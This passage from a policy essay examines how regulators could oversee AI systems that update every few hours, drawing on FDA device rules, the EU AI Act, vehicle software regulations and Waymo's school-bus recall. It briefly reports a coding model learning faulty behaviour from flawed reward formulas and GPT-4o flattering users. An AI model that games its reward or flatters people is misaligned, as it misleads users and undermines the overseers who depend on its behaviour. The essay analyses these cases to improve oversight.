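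The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The consultancy Innolitics strongly supports this in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It argues that a study before sale measures one version, frozen months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics earns money by helping companies get such devices authorised, but its argument is good for faults that doctors notice quickly. If the X-ray model misses a tube, the radiologist will usually see it later in the queue. But if a chatbot wrongly tells a patient at home that a chest pain is harmless, perhaps nobody will report it, and monitoring would find the fault only after it had hurt people.

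Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will make the trade, because the agency has suggested something similar before and been reluctant to go through with it. Lenz also identifies a gap in the current quality rules, which require new testing when a design changes. Generative AI may change continuously, or perform worse over time, without any single change that would trigger a test.

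Many of these devices will depend on a model that another company can update. The device maker can't write a plan for changes it doesn't control and may not hear about. Innolitics had earlier asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch an unannounced change. Nightly testing would catch a large fall in accuracy, but a small test set could easily miss a fault that affects only one type of question. The device maker should also insist on a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of any replacement.

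Kim (2026), a researcher in law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks the FDA should stop regulating medical AI as a device. American manufacturers can usually sell a new device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and Kim calls that theory "fundamentally incompatible" with machine learning. Two models can indeed have the same accuracy and fail on different patients. But the change control plan is one of the parts of device law that handles this problem best, because manufacturers must run new tests on each version and can't assume that a retrained model is still the same product.

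None of this is settled. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The FDA received more than 500 comments with varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington thinks a formal policy could be months or years away.

### Substantial modification in Europe

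The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems but involves the authorities much less. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan in its first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation don't count as substantial.

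An insurer's pricing assistant could therefore keep learning from new claims if its provider had planned for this. But the Act doesn't specify how precise the plan has to be. The provider might commit to keeping the model's prices within 5% of the tested version's for customers with the same risk, which an auditor could check, or write only that the model will improve with experience, which would cover almost any change.

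For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, other than some biometric ones, the provider carries out the assessment itself. No official has to approve the plan or any new assessment. This avoids delays, but the company that wants to release the update also decides whether it is substantial. An authority can disagree after the update has reached customers.

Rules for general-purpose models have the same weakness. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules apply to models that companies use internally. Under the European rules, a company has to reassess a model when its capabilities change significantly, but the company decides what "significantly" means. California's SB 53 doesn't define which changes to an internal system require a new disclosure between reports. Kwon and Casper argue that these rules assume discrete releases,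 while an internal model may change continuously because no customers depend on a stable version.

### UN Regulation No. 156 and its identification number

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires approval of a carmaker's process for updating car software and of some of the updates themselves. The carmaker first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system. An authority checks that the company can identify every version, work out which cars should receive an update, test whether the update is compatible with them and protect it from tampering.

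Before releasing an update, the carmaker must determine whether the update affects anything the authority checked when approving the car, such as steering or braking. If it doesn't, the company can record its reasoning and release the update. If it does, the company must go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. The car must also be able to return to the earlier version, or to a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails.

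The regulation introduced an identification number called the RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of another UN regulation. The number for steering, for instance, identifies all the software that matters to the car's steering approval, even if it runs on several computers. The number changes when the carmaker changes that software in a way that matters to the approval, but not when the company updates the music player. An inspector can read the number from the car and check that it matches the approved software.

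A second number of this kind would be useful for AI systems. The manifest number in CodeBot's records changes with every release, so a customer can't tell from it alone whether anyone has approved the current version. An approval number would identify the plan the version was released under and the reference version the provider had to compare it with. A hospital could then refuse to use a version whose approval number it didn't recognise.

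### China's rules for cars

China sorts updates in more detail. In February 2025 two government bodies issued a notice on cars with driver assistance, which the law firm CMS summarises in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. It provides four routes:

| Update | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File a record, then release it |
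| Changes those parameters | Get a permit for the changed product and file a record first |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Get a separate permit |
| Corrects a defect | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars |

Chinese carmakers must file a record of every update, tell owners what it will change, and get their confirmation before installing it. The market regulator examines the filings partly to stop companies from using updates to hide defects. American law treats a defect correction as a recall for the same reason, but NHTSA had to ask Tesla about its 2021 update afterwards, whereas the Chinese regulator would have had a filing. The Chinese notice that sets these requirements has no penalties of its own. Under China's existing recall rules, a company that fails to file required information and ignores an order to do so can be fined 50,000 to 200,000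 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $28,000). That is trivial for a carmaker, so the authorities' power to withhold permits or revoke a licence matters far more.

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed at high speed and killed three people. It had been in an assisted driving mode just before the collision. The following month, China's industry ministry told carmakers they could no longer run public beta tests and would need approval to send updates to customers' cars, according to media reports cited in ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025).

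The crash doesn't explain all of this, since the February notice came a month earlier and Tesla had suspended a limited trial of its Full Self-Driving system in China several days before the collision. The reported ban is stricter than the notice, which allows minor updates after a filing. The reports describe a ministry meeting and not a published rule, so it isn't clear whether the ministry meant to stop allowing these updates.

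A ban on public beta tests protects bystanders, but it also stops a company from trying an update on a small group of customers first, so the update may go to all of them at once. The ban makes sense only if the tests before approval are good enough to replace a staged release, and they usually won't be good enough to catch rare faults.

### Could any of these rules handle a release every five hours?

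| Rules | Who decides whether an update needs approval | A release every five hours |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The maker, using a plan the FDA has authorised | Allowed in principle, but each version needs its own tests and records |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Allowed if the provider planned the changes |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | The carmaker, using a process an authority has certified | Practical only for software that doesn't affect the car's approval |
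| China's notice of 2025 | The carmaker, using official categories, with filings the regulator can check | Impractical, because owners must confirm every update |

The European rules handle rapid updates best, mainly because they require the least outside checking. The FDA's guidance mentions devices that adapt continuously, but it calls for the maker to tell users about important changes. Nobody would read 1,750 notices a year, so a provider could send a monthly summary and immediate warnings about any change that affects how people should use the system.

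A more basic problem with applying the UN and Chinese rules to AI is that they depend on engineers knowing which parts of a car an update affects. Carmakers often know this, because the braking software is separate from the music player. But retraining Composer adjusts all its weights, so an update meant to improve code editing might also weaken refusals. An AI provider can classify changes to tools and filters by component, but it has to classify changes to the weights by their measured effects.

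### Approving the process

If nobody can review every version, an authority can review the process that produces them. For CodeBot, it would examine where the training data comes from, which user actions earn a reward, what tests each version must pass, who can stop a release and how quickly the provider can roll back. The provider would then release any version that came through this process and passed the tests.

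For ordinary software, the US Department of Defense can grant a "continuous authority to operate", which lets a program keep its security authorisation while its code changes, as long as it keeps up the agreed monitoring and development practices. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) used an invented AI project to test the department's wider rules for buying software. They found that the rules suit frequent releases but give weak or no direction on when to retrain a model and how to manage drift. An authority approving AI updates therefore can't simply reuse a process designed for ordinary code.

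A company can follow a good process and still release a bad model. Cursor had test suites and monitoring when Composer learned to make invalid tool calls and ask unnecessary questions. The authority should therefore also test some versions itself, chosen at random. If 5% of versions have a serious fault, testing 12 a year gives it a 46% chance of finding at least one faulty version, and testing 60 gives it a 95% chance. Either is far less work than testing 1,750, although the provider has to keep its old checkpoints.

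The process will also need to change. The FDA expects makers to apply again if they alter their plan. If that rule had been applied strictly to Composer, Cursor would have needed permission before correcting either of its faulty reward formulas, and the model would have kept learning from the faulty formula in the meantime. The plan could let the provider add a penalty for a newly discovered fault without asking first. Adding a new reward, such as one for keeping users in longer conversations, should need approval because it gives the model a new goal.

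### Limits on drift from the reference version

A plan also needs a limit on how much the system can change before someone outside the company reviews it again. As in tests for slow declines, the change should be measured against the approved reference version. If CodeBot's plan only required each version's refusal rate for harmful requests to be within 1 percentage point of the previous version's, ten releases could lower the rate from 98% to 88% in about two days without breaking the rule.

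The provider should have to show that an update is within the limit. A rule that blocks an update only after the provider finds a significant decline gives providers a reason to run small tests, which often miss such declines. The FDA's intensive-care alarm example uses a stricter method, a non-inferiority test, in which the maker must show that any loss of performance is smaller than an agreed margin.

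With a margin of 1 point and the usual statistical settings, a version of CodeBot that is exactly as good as the reference needs about 3,100 test cases to have an 80% chance of passing. A version that is half a point worse needs about 13,800. The provider therefore has to produce more evidence as the model gets closer to the limit, where an authority would want more evidence anyway.

Frequent releases can still make the test unreliable, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A version exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing. A company on a five-hour cycle makes about 34 attempts a week. If every version is at the limit and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 58%. A failed test should therefore stop all automatic releases until a person has found the cause.

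Separate limits can also miss a broad decline. If 20 kinds of safe behaviour each get worse by 0.9 points, CodeBot has become less safe overall without breaking any 1-point limit. The plan should therefore also set a tighter limit on the average decline. For dangerous abilities, such as writing attack code, it should limit improvement instead. The FDA's examples rarely cover improvements that make a product more dangerous, because most device makers want their products to get better at everything they do.

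These limits cover only what the provider measures, so the system should also get a full outside review at regular intervals, even if no limit has been reached. Every six months would be reasonable for a system like CodeBot. The three years allowed for a carmaker's certificate would be far too long, because a company that updates its system every five hours would release more than 5,000 versions in that time.

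The provider should be allowed to adopt a new reference version only after such a review. American device law has a similar rule. A company that wants to show its new device is equivalent to one with a change control plan must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed before any changes were made under the plan. The company can use a changed version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application. Without this rule, one maker's gradual changes could lower the standard for everyone else.

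### Urgent repairs

Some repairs can't wait even a few days. American rules already let the maker of a high-risk medical device strengthen a warning or add a manufacturing check before the FDA approves the change, as long as the maker has applied for approval. An AI law could similarly let providers release certain repairs first and have them reviewed afterwards.

The emergency route should cover only rollbacks to an approved version and changes that restrict the system, such as switching off a tool, tightening a filter or adding a restriction to the system prompt. OpenAI could have used this route for both the prompt change and the rollback it made after a GPT-4o update led the model to flatter users. New weights shouldn't qualify, because retraining can cause unrelated faults. If only new weights can fix the problem, the provider can restrict or switch off the affected feature while it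 tests them.

Restrictions can do harm too. A filter that blocks questions about drug doses might stop a dangerous answer but also keep a nurse from getting information urgently needed. The provider should tell the authority about the repair within a day and submit test results within perhaps two weeks, including how many harmless requests the repair has blocked. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority should decide whether the restriction stays, because letting it expire automatically could bring back the original fault.

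CodeBot's provider could use this route for its new system prompt and filter, which would avoid most of the 15,200 unsafe pages. The retrained checkpoint would go through the normal process. Its corrected reward adds a penalty for insecure code. The plan could allow that change in advance, but the provider would still have to show that the new version was within every limit.

A company might also use the emergency route to correct an embarrassing fault quietly. Its first notice should therefore identify the fault, the versions affected and the date the company learned of it, as a recall notice does for a car. If a company keeps making emergency repairs to the same system, the authority should check whether the company's ordinary tests are good enough, and suspend its permission to release updates without approval if they aren't.

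## Confirming that a repair worked and reached every copy

A repair that passes its tests and is approved can still leave people exposed to the fault, either because it doesn't work in real use or because some copies of the system never receive it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, could rule out missed copies when it repaired its cars in November 2025, because it owned every car and updated them all. But a year later, NHTSA is still trying to determine whether the repair worked.

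### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is extended from the side. On 22 September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*.

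The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its 519 buses, all of which had cameras to catch drivers who passed illegally. The footage showed Waymo cars passing illegally many times, although no bus driver had reported it, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

Waymo's engineers had also noticed a problem, and the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, traced it to a software release of 20 August that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on to clear the road because the software treated it as being in the bus's way. Waymo found the cause in October and installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November.

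On 5 November, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD about the updates. The district's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m., and Waymo refused.

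Those five violations are weaker evidence against the repair than they seem. The district understood from the letter that the updates were in place, but Waymo had only begun installing them that day. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 violations to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the updates. Some or all of the five cars may therefore still have been running the old software. A violation on 1 December is much better evidence against the repair, because every car had the update by then. The bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*.

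Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, as American law requires even when a software update has already corrected the defect. It said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park to test two of its cars for four hours. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes a district official who said "another two or three violations" followed. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total.

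On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for an Austin school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the independent accident investigator. There was no crash. Two days later, the district recorded another incident, with a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB is examining these and similar cases, and its March preliminary report gave no probable cause.

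On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, most of which happened after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the repair failed. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no school-bus citations since March.

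### Whether the update was installed and whether the behaviour stopped

Waymo could prove that it had installed the update by checking the software on each car. Showing that the cars had stopped passing school buses was harder, partly because Waymo and Austin's school district counted different things. The district counted 19 violations, while Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault in its recall report. At least seven violations are missing from Waymo's figure, either because they had another cause or because Waymo hadn't received or matched the citations.

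The recall covered one cause, an error in which the software wrongly treated the car as blocking the bus. In January the car passed the bus because a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo gave a different explanation for the Atlanta case, saying that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that its lights and stop sign weren't visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The November update could have worked as intended without preventing either case. NHTSA sensibly defined the problem by the behaviour, since the cause makes no difference to a child getting off the bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asks Waymo about every case the company knows of in which a car passed a bus with its stop arm out, whatever the reason.

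Austin's figures don't show how much the update helped. The count of violations rose by five between mid-November and mid-January. If that period contained about five and a half weeks of school, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced about eight violations. At that rate, five or fewer would happen by chance about one time in six, so the figures are compatible with a partial improvement or none. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a better measure, since Waymo may have been running more cars by then. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters and the exact software version involved in each incident.

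Waymo's claim of no citations since March is more encouraging. If it is complete, it covers roughly 20 weeks of school, in which the old rate would have produced about 30 violations in Austin alone. Chance can't explain a gap that large. The most likely explanation is that something Waymo did after November worked better than the November update, though a change in where or when its cars drive could have the same effect.

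The claim also depends on someone being there to issue a citation. The safety researcher Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases are probably "the tip of an iceberg", because many places have no cameras on their buses. NHTSA's statement gives this some support. Austin's published count was 19 before the update was complete and about five in the two months after it. If most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the update, the agency must know of others, from later months, other cities or Waymo's own records. Readers can't tell which, because NHTSA has marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

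Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't show that the repair worked, though it may well be correct and is a fair argument against banning robotaxis. Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, and Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But a company's cars can be safer than human drivers and still have a fault the company told a regulator it had fixed.

### When to close a fault

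An AI provider needs to decide in advance what evidence would justify treating a fault as fixed. For example, CodeBot's retrained version is meant to cut the share of login pages with unencrypted passwords from 8% back to 2%.

Engineers should first reproduce the fault on the old version. If they can't, a clean result on the new version doesn't show that the repair worked. They also need enough attempts, because if a fault appears in 8% of answers, an unrepaired model has a 43% chance of answering ten requests without showing it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, they would need about 150 clean answers in a row. A model that still makes the mistake 2% of the time would usually fail such a test, so engineers should compare its rate with the reference version's instead of requiring every answer to be clean.

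They then need to try variants. For CodeBot, these would include other programming languages, password-reset pages, requests from people who say they are in a hurry, and conversations in which a saved note calls the website a demonstration. People who didn't design the repair should write some of the variants, because the designers will tend to test the cause they have in mind. For Waymo, the variants would have been roads with several lanes, buses at odd angles, other drivers ignoring the stop arm, and remote assistants giving wrong answers. Four hours in a car park probably couldn't cover all of these.

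The provider then monitors live use for a period fixed beforehand, which must be longer if it wants to confirm a larger improvement. At Austin's old rate of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation would have been good evidence that the rate had fallen at all. Confirming a 90% fall would have taken 20 clean weeks. Only weeks in which the fault could occur should count, so a test involving school buses should exclude July, when schools are closed.

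CodeBot writes 200,000 login pages a month, so its provider could collect enough in a day to check the repair. The provider should still monitor them for at least a month, because the mix of customers changes and further training could bring the fault back. If CodeBot gets a new version every five hours, about 146 versions will be released that month. The evidence then applies to the series of versions as a whole, and the test for unencrypted passwords has to stay in the release suite permanently.

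At least some of the evidence should come from a source the provider doesn't control. Waymo's own monitoring caught what the company later identified as the first known case of the fault, on 22 September, without any citation. But the evidence that the problem had continued after the update came from cameras that a school district had installed to fine ordinary motorists. The cameras caught it because they recorded every vehicle that passed, including ones nobody suspected.

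Few AI faults have such a convenient outside source of evidence. For CodeBot, an independent security company could scan newly published websites, and data protection authorities could ask businesses reporting a theft which tool wrote their code. For a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, the provider might have to pay clinics to record cases where patients relied on its advice. Where no outside source exists, the provider should say so when it closes the fault, because its confidence then rests only on its own checks.

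Finally, the provider should write down what will reopen the case. For a fault that could kill someone, one confirmed case on an updated copy is enough. By that standard, Waymo's repair should have been back under review on 1 December 2025, more than a week before the company filed the recall. NHTSA's original inquiry stayed open, so the agency hadn't accepted the repair, but its formal query into the remedy came 11 months later. CodeBot will write a few unsafe pages even when it is working normally, so its provider could reopen the case when the monthly rate of unsafe pages passes a threshold such as 3%, or when engineers can reproduce a complaint much more often on the current version than on the reference version. Someone other than the repair team's manager should decide whether to reopen it.

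Reopening a case should also bring back a temporary restriction. NHTSA already records interim remedies separately from final ones. When Waymo recalled its software in 2026 because its cars might drive into floodwater, NHTSA's records showed that all affected vehicles had received an interim remedy of tighter weather limits and updated maps by 20 April, and that the final remedy was still under development. In the school bus case, Austin wanted a restriction that would have taken the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo could reasonably call that excessive, but it might have offered a narrower restriction, such as avoiding streets with scheduled bus stops while the buses were running.

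### Copies that an update may miss

Waymo knew exactly how many cars had the faulty software, but an AI provider may not know how many copies of its model exist. Even with a complete list, the provider couldn't update them all.

If a provider has published a model's weights, it can release a corrected version but can't delete the old one from other people's computers. Download figures are a poor guide to how many copies are in use, since one person may download a model and never run it while another copies it to a thousand machines. The provider can put a warning on the download page, ask the large hosting services to replace the faulty version, and publish the faulty version's cryptographic hash so that anyone can check whether they have it. These steps are worth taking for an accidental fault such as CodeBot's, because most users would want the correction, but they don't work for a model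 that helps people write malware, because those who want malware will deliberately keep the old version. A provider deciding whether to publish a model with dangerous abilities therefore can't rely on repairing it later.

Other copies stay on the provider's servers but don't change, because a customer has chosen a dated version or has a contract that fixes one. These are much easier to deal with because the provider can see who is using the faulty version and how often, and can write to each customer. If the contract allows it, the provider can also add a filter in front of the old model without changing its weights. But it can't assume that a customer will read the message, or that the person who reads it can arrange to test a new version that week.

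A correction to a model may not fit the products built on it. If Moonshot corrected a fault in Kimi K2.5, the model on which Cursor built Composer 2, Composer 2 might still have the fault, perhaps in a form altered by Cursor's training, or that training might already have removed it. If the fault remained, Cursor would have to repeat its training from the corrected model or develop its own repair. The original developer should therefore send its customers the test for the fault as well as the correction, and ask each to report whether its product is repaired, unaffected or still under examination. It should count the products of customers who don't reply as unrepaired.

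Copies that had each learned from a single user would be the hardest to check. A provider could update the shared model underneath, but the adapter trained on a user's own behaviour might bring the fault back. Testing every copy directly would be expensive and intrusive. If the provider tested 300 copies chosen at random from a million and found no fault, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were faulty, but almost 10,000 people could still have a faulty copy. It would do better to have the software run the test automatically on every copy and send back only a pass or a fail. Copies that failed could go back to an earlier state, though their users would lose some of what the model had learned about them.

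A provider that measures only its newest version will overstate its success. Suppose the current CodeBot handles 85% of the 200,000 login pages each month, contracts fix the old version for 10%, and downloaded copies write the other 5%. The repair cuts the share of unsafe pages to 2% in the current version, and the old copies stay at 8%:

170,000 × 0.02 + 30,000 × 0.08 = 3,400 + 2,400 = 5,800

The true rate is 2.9%, and the old copies account for 15% of use but 41% of the unsafe pages. Moving everyone to the new version would prevent 1,800 unsafe pages a month, slightly more than would be prevented by halving the current version's fault rate again. The provider's closing report should give the rate for each group of copies and a labeled estimate for copies the provider can't see.

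### Stable versions and forced updates

Should a provider be able to replace a version that its customer wants to keep? Customers can have good reasons to refuse. A hospital that has spent three months testing an appointment assistant knows how that version behaves and has trained its staff to catch its mistakes. A new version might introduce a fault that affects the hospital while fixing one it never encounters. A researcher whose model changes halfway through a study may not be able to compare the earlier and later results. For the maker of an authorised medical device, an update outside its change control plan could make the device illegal to sell.

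People can also prefer the old version. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some had grown attached to the agreeableness that OpenAI had been trying to reduce, so their preference is a poor guide to safety. But they still lost something they valued, and a company that calls every change an improvement will tend to overlook such losses.

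Forced updates can also go badly wrong. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Many customers had set CrowdStrike's main software to stay one version behind as a precaution, but the setting didn't apply to this kind of update.

The argument for forcing updates is that many people won't install them in time, and others suffer as a result. Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack spread through computers that still had the flaw, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The patients had no say in when the hospitals updated their computers. Announcing a fix can also increase the danger to anyone who hasn't installed it, because attackers can study the fix to find the flaw.

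Whether a customer can refuse a correction should depend on who bears the risk. If a fault harms only a customer who understands it and has chosen to keep it, a clear warning is enough. For example, a novelist who likes an old model's prose should be free to put up with its factual mistakes. But if the fault endangers others, as CodeBot's does when it exposes shoppers' passwords, the customer shouldn't be able to refuse a correction indefinitely.

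Even then, the provider should force as few changes on customers as possible. A filter that blocks unencrypted passwords would protect shoppers while leaving the hospital's or the shop's model otherwise unchanged. The provider could add it to a few customers' systems at a time, tell them what it blocks, and remove it if it causes trouble. New weights can change any of the model's behavior, so customers should normally get notice and time to test them. If restrictions can't make the old version safe, the provider should set a date for withdrawing it, and withdraw it sooner if people are being hurt.

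Supporting several versions costs more than keeping everybody on one. The provider has to test each restriction on every version it still supports, and a small company might manage only two. Providers could charge customers for the extra work and promise support for a fixed period, say 18 months, so that a hospital knows when it will have to test a replacement. Retiring old models also saves providers money by freeing expensive computers, so they might be tempted to describe a cost saving as a safety measure. They should therefore give the same notice for any forced update as for an emergency repair, and provide evidence that the correction works in a form an outside body can check.

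None of this is possible for a model running on a customer's own machines unless the provider has kept some remote control over it. A remote off switch would let the provider stop a dangerous copy, but a thief who gained access to the switch could stop every copy at once, and a business may not want its supplier to have that power. For most uses, it is better for a version to stop working after a set date unless the customer renews it, since a lost connection or a stolen key wouldn't shut it down immediately. A hospital would need a guaranteed grace period. The time limit would work with customers who had forgotten to update, but anyone determined not to update could remove it if they had the weights and enough skill.
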